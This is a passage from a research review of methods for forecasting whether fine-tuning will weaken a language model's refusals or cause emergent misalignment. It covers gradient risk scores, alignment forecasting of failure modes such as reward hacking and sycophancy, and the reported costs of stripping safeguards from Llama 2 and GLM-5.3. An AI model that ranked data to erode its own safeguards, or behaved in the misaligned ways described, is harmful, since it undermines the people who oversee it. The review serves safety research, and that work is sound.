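Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients link insecure code to the emergent misalignment it causes. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers.

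The measure is AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The control was the same analysis with gradients from the same models before they were trained on insecure code.

| Model | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

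The 0.865 is a good result for diagnosis, but it isn't a forecast. Someone deciding whether to train on the code would have only the model from before training, and for Mistral, that model's gradients did slightly worse than chance. They would also lack the harmful answers, which came from the fine-tuned models.

The signal also depends on which model computes the gradients. The misaligned Mistral model still scored 0.832 on Qwen's harmful answers, but Qwen scored only 0.247 on Mistral's, meaning it usually ranked the secure code as more dangerous.

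Ordinary loss of refusal seems easier to forecast than the unrelated misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. The Tulu 3 ranking used gradients from a Qwen3-0.6B model that had not first been misaligned, and removing the riskiest fifth of the data made models from three families harder to jailbreak. Reddy and colleagues suggest that insecure code leads to unrelated misbehaviour less directly, so the effect depends more on the model and its current state.

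### Scoring against a danger direction

Wang and colleagues, the group behind *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compare each example with complete fine-tuning runs. (A different Wang led the work on adding dataset averages to activations.) They fine-tune one copy of the model on unsafe answers and another on preferences for safe ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives a danger direction and a safety direction. For each weight matrix, they compute the change that one training step on the example would make, rescale it to length 1, and calculate

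score = (change · danger direction) − (change · safety direction)

The example's risk score is the sum over all matrices.

Under the Taylor approximation, the dot product of the example's step with the danger direction is roughly the learning rate times the drop in the example's loss from the original model to the dangerous one. An example is therefore risky if its answer is more likely under the dangerous model than under the original, and this increase is larger than the safe model's. The approximation is rough here because its error grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and a complete fine-tune moves them far.

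The rescaling is essential. Very short answers have high average losses, partly because the model assigns a low probability to the text ending so soon, and high losses produce large gradients. Without rescaling, the scores favoured short answers, and the thousand examples ranked riskiest did less damage than the thousand ranked in the middle.

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues ranked public datasets of everyday instructions, took five subsets of 1,000 examples from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. They compared the outcome with a ranking by a reward model, a network that reads an answer and rates how safe it is. These are the harmful-compliance rates for Qwen3-8B trained on parts of the Dolly dataset:

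| Subset | Ranked by risk score | Ranked by reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| Second | 29.5% | 14.9% |
| Middle | 10.2% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.3% | 13.8% |
| Safest | 2.6% | 5.5% |

The rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction, compared with one in six for the reward model. This is much stronger evidence of ranking ability than the four-dataset comparison in the previous section, because the gap between the top and bottom subsets is far larger than the usual variation between random seeds.

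Averaged over all settings, though, the riskiest subsets reached 53% under the risk scores and 52% under the reward model, while the safest subsets reached 3% and 8%. So nearly all of the risk scores' advantage over the reward model, whose ratings are based on the text alone, came from finding safe data, which matters more to a developer than to someone trying to strip safeguards.

Computing the scores also requires training. Besides the two reference runs, Wang and colleagues needed a pilot fine-tune, and they computed the danger part of the score at a late checkpoint where the model's safety was most sensitive to further change. At a less sensitive starting point, the riskiest subset of Dolly reached only 38%. They usually took the most sensitive checkpoint, but in 3 of the 12 settings they chose a lower-ranked one because, they explain, the first choice gave scores that didn't consistently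 predict the damage. Making that choice requires training on the subsets first, so the 10 out of 12 result probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

Scores computed on one model can be reused for another. Scores from Llama-3.1-8B ranked data correctly for Qwen3-8B and vice versa, and scores from Qwen3-8B also worked for Qwen3-32B.

### From example answers to concepts

Comparing the gradients of training examples with those of a particular harmful answer can favor examples that resemble the answer only superficially. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a fine-tuned model recommended violence to a user who asked about revenge, in an answer that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. A standard attribution method traced the answer to training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

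Their remedy is to replace the harmful answer with a concept. They take a direction v in activation space that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and ask which training examples would most increase the model's activity along it. The score is

influence = g_concept · H⁻¹ g_train

where g_concept is the gradient of that activity. H is the Hessian, a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss, and using its inverse takes account of how firmly the rest of the training data holds each parameter in place. In the revenge case, this version pointed to examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

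If we ignore curvature by setting H to the identity matrix, only the plain dot product of the first-order forecast remains. Kowal and colleagues show that, with further simplifications, the gradients disappear altogether:

projection difference = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

The vector filter is an even simpler score that drops the model's own answer and measures only how strongly the training answer expresses the concept. So some activation-based methods are approximations of the gradient-based ones. They are also much faster. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the work of preparing the Hessian, while the projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

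Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. They ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking and retrained. Concept Influence separated the examples best for the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B. On the insecure-code dataset, training on the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the highest-ranked examples produced a score about ten times as high. The vector filter did well when the training data resembled the behaviour, but sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with wrong answers, which don't look evil.

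On a real dataset of assistant conversations, however, the vector filter worked best, though it needs the least compute. Training on the whole dataset raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well.

Only the methods that take less compute, the projection difference and the vector filter, can serve as forecasts, because they need only the original model. They are less reliable when the training data doesn't resemble the harm it causes, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Concept Influence computed its gradients from answers the fine-tuned model had already given, so it explains damage after it has happened. The experiments also measured character traits, not refusal.

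### How curvature could mislead the forecast

The first-order forecast covers one small step. A real run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each changes the gradients that the next one uses. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a dangerous run can therefore look safe at the start.

They assume that the original model already answers harmful requests ideally. The safety loss is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, and the first-order forecast is zero for every possible dataset. (An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption about how quickly the loss rises nearby.) Any damage must come from curvature:

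rise in safety loss ≈ ½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here Δθ is the total change in the parameters, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's answers change when the parameters move in each direction.

The argument then holds only if a few directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in F, the first training gradient has almost no component along those directions, and the training gradient turns towards them as the parameters change.

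Suppose a toy model has a harmless parameter x and a sensitive one y, both starting at 0. The safety loss is y², and the training loss is −x − xy. The training gradient is (−1 − y, −x), which at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. Once x has grown, the second entry is nonzero, so y changes too. After a training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), x is about t, y is about t²/2 and the safety loss is about t⁴/4. The safety loss is about 0.0004 at t = 0.2 and 0.0064 at t = 0.4, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

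Springer and colleagues derive the same pattern for the general case. Movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that movement, so early safety loss grows with t⁴. If the first gradient already pointed into the sensitive directions, the damage would grow with t².

The proof seems to have a gap. It bounds the damage from below by a t⁴ term minus an error that may be as large as t³, and when the training time t is short, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1). As written, the bound doesn't guarantee any damage early in training, which is where it is meant to apply. The toy case avoids the problem only because its safety loss has no cubic term.

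The researchers also didn't measure how damage grows over a run or how strongly the gradient turns, and they say the latter would take too much computation. Evidence from other groups is mixed. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, safety declined slowly and then collapsed, much as a fourth-power law would suggest. But the parameters moved towards the danger direction fastest at the beginning, when, under the theory, they should barely move towards the sensitive directions. The quick early damage in Cao and colleagues' runs doesn't fit either, because fourth-power growth over the whole run would have produced almost no damage in the first 25 of 200 steps. Neither comparison is decisive, because the law describes the safety loss in early training, not the compliance rate.

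### The Overlap Score

The experiments by Springer and colleagues instead tested a simpler quantity, the Overlap Score. They estimate F from 100 safe answers, take the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection P, and compute

Overlap Score = (PΔW)ᵀ F (PΔW)

The score is high when fine-tuning has moved the weights in directions that matter for safe answers. The experiments covered two small models fine-tuned on seven datasets, and an AI judge rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the results when all parameters could change.

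| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Overlap Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.11 | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | low |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | low |
| School mathematics, 100 examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | low |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | not clearly higher |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | high |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | high |
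| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | high |

The score separated the datasets well, except for the selected Alpaca examples, which other researchers had picked by matching gradients on an older Llama model. A score would be most valuable for these examples because they look harmless, whereas a person could spot the bad medical and financial advice by reading it. The mathematics problems also received a low score, though they made Qwen nearly as harmful as the selected Alpaca examples did.

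With LoRA, the Overlap Score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original F does not cover.

They present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the weight changes from a finished fine-tune. As tested, it could let a developer skip the safety evaluation afterwards, but not the training.

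### Forecasting a long run

Even if the fourth-power law is wrong, first-order forecasts become less accurate over long runs. The true change in safety loss is roughly the sum of −η × (g_safe · g_train) over all steps, with both gradients recalculated at each step. A forecast made at the start uses the initial gradients for every step, even though the gradients change as the parameters move.

The gradient experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that training data can look favourable at the first step and still seriously weaken safeguards. The 100 examples that conflicted least with safety did less damage than 100 random ones in every version of the model they tried, so the gradients contained useful information. But the harmful-compliance rate still rose from 0% to more than 52%.

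In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models trained on the safest thousand examples stayed at about 3% on average. The two groups used different scores, models and training methods, and training intensity alone can make a large difference. When Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate, harmful compliance after training on the riskiest subset of Dolly fell from 71% to 14%, although the five subsets stayed in the same order.

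First-order scores are more reliable for comparing datasets under the same training settings than for predicting whether a particular run will leave the model's refusals intact. Recalculating the gradients partway through training should make the scores more accurate, but that requires doing at least part of the run that the forecast was meant to replace.

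## Can fine-tuning be forecast without looking inside the model?

Only people who have a model's weights can compute its activations and gradients. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service has only its own training data and the model's answers. Alignment forecasting, a method from Chen and colleagues, needs only these to estimate the risk of a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. Other forecasting methods use data from completed training runs, often with a short trial of the new run, but most predict how well a model will perform its task rather than how safe it will be.

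### What counts as a bad outcome

The benchmark for alignment forecasting has over 5,000 questions, each about one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers with a subtle flaw, such as overconfident financial predictions, and the researchers kept only answers that an AI safety reviewer would let through. Six contain verified factual answers and serve as controls. The other 16 come from two public collections of ordinary requests and answers, with flawed examples mixed in at rates from 0% to 50%.

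To measure the actual effect of fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them multiple-choice questions before and after. Each failure mode has 200 questions with four options, exactly one of which is misaligned. In one question about sycophancy, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option is to applaud the plan. The model answers every question 20 times, and its score is the average share of misaligned choices.

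A failure mode counts as having emerged if the increase in this score passes two checks. It must be consistent across the 200 questions, according to a paired Wilcoxon test with p < 0.05. It must also be larger than

floor = μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six factual datasets cause in the same model. The researchers choose the multiplier K separately for each model, so that harmless data rarely passes. Suppose the factual datasets raise a model's sycophancy score by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The floor is then 1 point, so a rise from 3% to 5% counts and a rise from 3% to 3.8% does not.

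The label only records increases. A dataset that makes a model safer gets the same label as one that does nothing.

### Four signals and a formula

The forecaster combines four signals, all available before the target model trains on the new data:

- The base rate is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- Coherence is how consistently and deliberately the data pushes towards this particular failure mode. An AI agent samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and a second AI model reads the report and gives a score from 0 to 100.
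- Spillover is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failure modes. It matters because a dataset that causes one kind of misbehaviour usually causes several.
- The initial rate is how often the model chooses the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the formula is

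s = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate + 2.40 × spillover − 0.50 × coherence − 0.19 × initial rate

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If all four signals are average, s is −1.97 and the probability is 12%. If spillover and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, s rises to −0.07 and the probability to 48%. If the base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the probability rises to 71%.

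Spillover is the maximum of the coherence scores, so the two signals are nearly the same (their correlation is 0.97), and a larger weight on spillover can offset a negative weight on coherence. The negative weight therefore need not mean that data aimed squarely at a failure mode is less likely to cause it. Dropping coherence does not make the forecasts worse.

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using only datasets the forecaster had not seen. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results for older models and wants a forecast for a new one. The failure mode emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or about 22%.

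The main measure is AUROC, which is the same as the AUC used in the insecure-code experiment. The combined forecaster scored 0.801, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for frontier models prompted directly. Its score ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 with other random splits of the models and datasets, so the figure depends a lot on which cases are in the test.

The table gives the AUROC for each signal alone and for the formula refitted without it. (The full formula scores 0.797 in this comparison, which uses slightly less training data.)

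| Signal | Alone | Formula without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.655 |
| Coherence | 0.717 | 0.802 |
| Spillover | 0.688 | 0.809 |
| Initial rate | 0.410 | 0.782 |

The base rate seems to be the most important signal, but it doesn't help someone choose between datasets because it is the same for all of them. Within a single failure mode, it therefore performs exactly at chance, while the full formula scores 0.792 because it also uses the reading of the data.

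Chen and colleagues' forecaster is much weaker at telling models apart, because only the initial rate depends on the target model, and it has a small weight. They acknowledge that the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general.

Frontier models do badly at forecasting alignment on their own, but they seem to have some ability to predict training outcomes. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how proposed changes to machine-learning code would affect its score on a task. The best model predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes, though it underestimated the large changes. The five models were mostly newer than those tested on alignment forecasting, which may partly explain why they did better.

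The prompted forecasters probably lacked experience. When Chen and colleagues showed three of them how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data, their scores rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 when given the four signals, almost as good as the formula, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. Always answering 22% would have given a better score of 0.173.

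### Why most flagged cases would be false alarms

Developers often want a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. On a version of the test with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, the forecaster's yes-or-no answers were right 69.7% of the time. This is its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on bad cases and on harmless ones.

In the original test, though, only 22% of cases were bad. Take 1,000 cases with that share, and assume that the forecaster is right about 69.7% of the bad cases and 69.7% of the harmless ones:

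| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 153 | 67 | 220 |
| Harmless | 236 | 544 | 780 |
| Total | 389 | 611 | 1,000 |

Of the 389 flagged cases, 153 (about 39%) are bad, compared with 11% of the cases that pass and 22% of all cases. The forecast is therefore informative, but a developer who rejected every flagged case would mostly reject harmless ones. Someone looking for harmful data could raise their chance of finding a bad case from 22% to 39% by choosing among the flagged ones.

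The result is sensitive to the assumption that both error rates are equal. A forecaster that caught 50% of bad cases and cleared 89.4% of harmless ones would have the same balanced accuracy, and 57% of its flags would be correct. If it instead caught 89.4% of bad cases and cleared 50% of harmless ones, only 34% of its flags would be correct.

### Lost refusals are one failure mode among sixteen

Most of the 16 failure modes, such as hallucination, reward hacking and encouraging delusions, have little to do with refusing harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals as related but distinct effects of fine-tuning, so a method that forecasts one may not forecast the other.

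Harmful compliance is the closest match to lost safeguards. Constraint subversion, in which a model gets around limits on how it is supposed to operate, is less closely related. Excessive refusal is roughly the opposite of lost safeguards, but an increase in it also counts as a bad outcome. One of the ten flawed datasets trains models to refuse harmless questions about history.

Harmful compliance is also among the failure modes with the least evidence. None of the ten flawed datasets targets it, and some providers' content filters blocked its test questions. The test had 27 pairings of a model and a dataset, each supplying at most one case per failure mode, so at most 27 of the 426 cases concern harmful compliance. The AUROC of 0.801 covers all the cases together, so it is weak evidence of how well harmful compliance can be forecast.

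The labelling rule can also miss damage to refusal. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary, harmless data often weakens refusal. If the six factual datasets also weaken a model's refusal, they raise the floor, and another dataset that does equal damage will not count as a bad outcome. The rule makes sense for detecting unusual corruption, but a developer who wants to preserve a model's refusals cares about the total loss, including the part that any fine-tuning would cause. Harmless data also gives the AI agent nothing suspicious to report, so the forecaster's main signals would probably be low for it.

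Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect stand-in for behaviour. A model might choose a harmful option from a list but not write harmful instructions, or the reverse. When the researchers used their forecasts to filter training data, the improvement on multiple-choice questions didn't clearly carry over to conversations. Some of the measured changes were also very small. Outside the factual datasets, 15% of the cases labelled as "emerged" involved an increase of less than one percentage point, though excluding such small increases from the test barely affects the AUROC.

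Every dataset had about 1,000 examples, and each model was trained with a single set of settings, so the forecaster cannot account for a longer run or a different learning rate. Such changes can matter a lot, as Wang and colleagues found when they lowered the learning rate.

### Learning from past runs and a short trial

A short trial run captures some of what alignment forecasting misses, because it uses the actual model, data and training settings. TuneAhead, a tool by Luo and colleagues, relies on a 100-step trial. It uses gradients, so it isn't strictly an outside view, but it treats them as summary statistics and learns from past runs how they relate to the outcome.

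TuneAhead describes each candidate run with 24 numbers. Fourteen come from the dataset, such as its size, the share of near-duplicates and how poorly a reference model predicts the text. The other ten come from a trial run, such as how quickly and how steadily the loss falls. A set of decision trees, fitted to completed runs, predicts the benchmark score from these numbers.

Luo and colleagues completed over 1,300 runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and held back 370 for testing. The typical error (root mean square) was 1.47 percentage points. With only the dataset numbers it was 3.50, and with only the trial numbers 3.38, so the two kinds of information complement each other. Results for other models were less accurate, which the researchers put down to having fewer past runs:

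| Model | Completed runs | Typical error (points) | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | over 1,300 | 1.47 | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 400 | 5.02 | 73.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 450 | 3.75 | 74.6% |

Even the accurate version is less reliable when the outcome of interest is rare. If success means a score above 55%, 38% of the test runs succeed, and essentially every run that TuneAhead recommends succeeds. If success means a score above 70%, only 2.9% of the test runs succeed. TuneAhead then recommends 8.8% of the runs, and about 28% of those reach the target.

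How long should a trial be? *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, by three of the researchers behind TuneAhead, models the expected squared error of a forecast after c trial steps as

error(c) = E₀ + A × c^(−α)

E₀ is the part of the error that no trial can remove, A is the size of the part that a trial can remove, and α is how fast that part shrinks as the trial gets longer. Suppose E₀ is 4 and A is 100. If α is 1, the error is 5 after 100 steps and 4.1 after 1,000, so the extra 900 steps barely help. If α is 0.25, the error falls from about 36 to about 22 over the same 900 steps, and the longer trial may well be worth running.

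If each step costs p, in the same units as the error, the best length is

c* = (αA / p)^(1/(α + 1))

With p = 0.01, this gives 100 steps for the fast case and about 520 for the slow one.

The framework sorts tasks into three groups on this basis. For sentiment classification, the dataset and model already determine the result, so a trial adds little. For school mathematics problems, uncertainty fades slowly, so a short trial can mislead. For tasks with very noisy labels, E₀ dominates, so even a long trial hardly helps. To estimate the curves, the researchers did 1,500 runs for each task and trial length and measured how much the results varied.

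E₀ is defined as the uncertainty left after observing the complete training run, which is a little odd, because anyone who has the complete run has the finished model and can test it. In practice, E₀ is the level at which the fitted curve flattens out. The framework is therefore more useful for thinking about trial length than for calculating a hard limit on predictability.

Its tasks all measure ordinary performance, and safety may change at different points in training. In Cao and colleagues' runs, much of the loss of refusal came early. Emergent misalignment seems to come later. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models through 40 steps of training on insecure code and found that, on average, 93% of the task learning happened before the misalignment appeared. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment typically fell between steps 8 and 24. A trial that stopped before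 misalignment appeared could show a model learning its task but give no sign that longer training would make it misaligned.

### Measuring how a model responds to training

TuneAhead needs a new trial for every candidate run. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) instead tests the model once and reuses the result. It first measures the model's performance in mathematics, code, science, reading and general text. It then trains four copies of the model for eight steps each, every copy on a small artificial exercise such as combining entries in a table, and records how each exercise changes the five measurements. The five original measurements and the 20 changes make 25 numbers.

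They use these numbers to predict how the model will respond to eight steps of training on real problems in mathematics, code, science or reading. They learn the relationship from other model families and finalise their predictions before training the new model. For Granite-3.1-8B, the typical error on a standardised scale was 0.544, compared with 1.172 for a forecast based on current performance alone.

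Predicting the direction of the change was harder. The version of the method designed to do so raised balanced accuracy from 0.366 to 0.754 on GLM-4-9B, but only from 0.654 to 0.657 on Granite. On GLM, it predicted the wrong direction for every clear effect of the science training.

The approach is appealing for safety because one set of measurements could be reused for many forecasts. But so far, Liu and colleagues have only predicted the effects of four training sets they had already tried on other models. They have not ranked unfamiliar datasets, predicted the outcome of a full-length fine-tune or measured refusal.

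### Who pays for the completed runs?

All of these forecasters have to learn from completed training runs. At 3 GPU-hours per run, the figure in Luo and colleagues' illustration, 1,300 runs would take about 3,900 GPU-hours. Screening ten candidates saves only 11.3 GPU-hours, so a developer with no existing runs would have to screen about 3,450 candidates to save as much compute as it took to build the tool.

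Published runs change this calculation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 public training runs and asked forecasters to predict the rest of each run from its first fifth. Showing language models the records of related runs reduced their error on loss curves by 39%. A small open model that the researchers trained on public runs matched the best large model on loss curves, and they have released both the data and their trained forecasters. (These forecasts concern losses and rewards, not safety, and no method reliably identified in advance the runs that would fail.)

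For alignment forecasting, Chen and colleagues fitted their formula to 2,336 cases from 154 combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy levelled off at around 1,000 cases. They have released the code and data. Someone who downloads them can make a forecast without fine-tuning anything, but needs to collect 4,000 multiple-choice answers from the target model for each failure mode and have AI models read the dataset. Forecasts are almost as accurate without the multiple-choice answers, since leaving out the initial rate they measure lowers the AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.782.

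Published runs would be less useful for TuneAhead, because its trial measurements depend on how a particular model trains. Luo and colleagues expect that a substantially different model may still need a small set of its own completed runs.

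## How cheap is it to remove safeguards without a forecast?

Removing safeguards is already quite cheap, which limits how much a forecast could help. Since 2023, researchers have removed the refusals from leading open-weight models for between $200 and $4,400, and anyone can download a model that someone else has modified.

### What it has cost

The lower figure comes from 2023, when Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B was among the most capable open-weight models. A team in a training programme for AI safety researchers used low-rank adaptation to remove nearly all of its refusals, with one rented GPU and less than $200. One engineer did most of the work. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that the original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests and the modified one refused 3. The modified model kept its general abilities, scoring 63% on a general-knowledge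 benchmark, compared with 62% for the original.

The team counted refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. This shows that the model had stopped refusing, but not that its answers were correct or useful.

By then, other people had released versions of Llama 2 that answered most harmful requests. Most of them had started from the base model, which Meta had not trained to refuse, and taught it to chat with data that contained no refusals, so they had no safeguards to remove. Anyone can do this when a company publishes its base model, and a forecast of damage to refusals is of no use to them.

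More recently, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk (2026) gives the details in *Open weights, no brakes*, a commentary on the findings. The 64% is for prompting alone, which costs practically nothing. The 100% is for a version whose weights Anthropic had edited to remove the refusals. The editing took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours.

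| Model | Cost | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B (2023) | under $200 | 78.9% | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.3 (2026), first attempt | about $4,400 | over 90% | 2–12% |
| GLM-5.3 (2026), experienced team | about $1,200 (estimate) | over 90% | – |

(The refusal rates for the two models come from different test requests, so the table doesn't show which model's safeguards were harder to remove. The 2–12% and the 100% compliance also come from separate tests. Anthropic ran each technique 50 times in the simulation, and after 50 successes in 50 attempts the true failure rate could still be about 6%.)

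The higher price for GLM-5.3 probably has more to do with its size than with better safeguards. Llama 2-Chat 70B fitted on a single GPU, while GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. The work is still quick with enough hardware, since 2,200 GPU-hours is about a day and a half on 64 GPUs.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that it profits if people conclude that open weights are dangerous. This is a reason for some caution about how Anthropic describes the risk, but less of a reason to doubt the price given for removing the model's refusals. Outsiders put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release, which they could hardly have done if removing the refusals were difficult.

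These figures limit what a forecast could add. A fine-tuning forecast doesn't apply to editing refusals out of the weights directly, because that isn't fine-tuning. If a similar tool existed for this technique and helped a beginner as much as experience does, it would save about $3,200. It also couldn't improve the result much. In the worst case, the edited model still refused 12% of harmful requests, so a perfect tool would raise compliance from 88% to 100%, which is about 14% more answers. In the best case, the gain would be 2%.

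### Downloading a modified model

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" that indicate missing safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan that November of all the platform's public model repositories, about 3.27 million, so roughly one in 500 had such a tag.

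The count is only a rough guide to how many different models people have modified. Uploaders choose the tags, so some modified models will have none, and some tagged ones may still refuse many requests. Several uploads may also be versions of the same model, though an attacker needs only one that works.

Someone who downloads a model whose safeguards have already been removed does not need to fine-tune it, forecast the result or know how the removal was done. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, acknowledges that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone.

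Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether that covers a model that merely lacks refusals. In early October 2026, the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another modified GLM-5.3 by the same developer stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The developer claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. If that is right, this free model is about as compliant as the version that cost Anthropic $4,400.

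People who want to modify a model themselves can also use ready-made tools, some of which build on published interpretability research. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of them, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine". 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, adds that Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. In the same article, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Nobody in either article offers data on what the downloaders do.

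Downloading carries a risk of malware, which Düzgün looked for and found in five repositories with 2,428 downloads in total. A large model is also expensive to run. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Anthropic's figures imply, a server with eight GPUs costs $384 a day. If GLM-5.3 needed one such server, running it for twelve days would cost more than removing its refusals did. For an experienced team, the running costs would exceed the cost of removal on the fourth day. Removal is therefore a minor part of the budget for anyone planning to use the model seriously, and any saving from a forecast would be smaller still.

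In the remaining cases, no suitable download exists. The model may be very new, the attacker may want to keep their plans private, or the developer may have built the model to resist tampering.

### Removing refusals is different from adding capability

Cheap fine-tuning mostly changes how often a model complies with requests and does little to make it more capable. If someone asks a weak model for help with a dangerous project after its refusals have been removed, it will answer, but the answer will be poor.

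The Safety Gap Toolkit, open-source software from the research organization FAR.AI, removes a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by suppressing the activations associated with refusal, and then runs three kinds of test. Multiple-choice questions measure the model's knowledge, open-ended harmful requests measure whether it complies, and a third test checks whether it still writes coherently, since a clumsy modification could leave it compliant but useless. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, used it to test the biochemical and cyber capabilities of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters.

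In their shorter account, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, define

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference in this number before and after the safeguards are gone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model answers 40% of hazardous biology questions correctly when it complies, a large one answers 80%, and removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. The share of all such questions answered correctly then rises from 2% to 38% for the small model and from 4% to 76% for the large one. Compliance rises equally in both models, but the increase in correct hazardous answers is twice as large for the large model (72 percentage points versus 36).

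Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The larger models knew more hazardous biology. The originals tended to refuse dangerous requests, while the modified versions mostly complied, so the gap in how much of it their answers revealed widened with size. For the fine-tuned versions, the researchers used only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, which leaves little to screen with a forecast.

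The measure is crude because it gives credit for guessing. A completely ignorant model would get 25% of four-option questions right, so with 95% compliance it would score 0.24. Subtracting the guesses in the invented example shrinks the small model's gap to 0.135 and the large one's to 0.495, which makes the large gap nearly four times the small one instead of twice. Multiplying the two averages also assumes that a model is no more likely to refuse the questions it could answer well. Dombrowski and colleagues list other limitations, including small datasets and only two ways of removing safeguards, so a more skilful attacker might get more out of the same models.

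Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous someone could make it by training it to be better at harmful tasks. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

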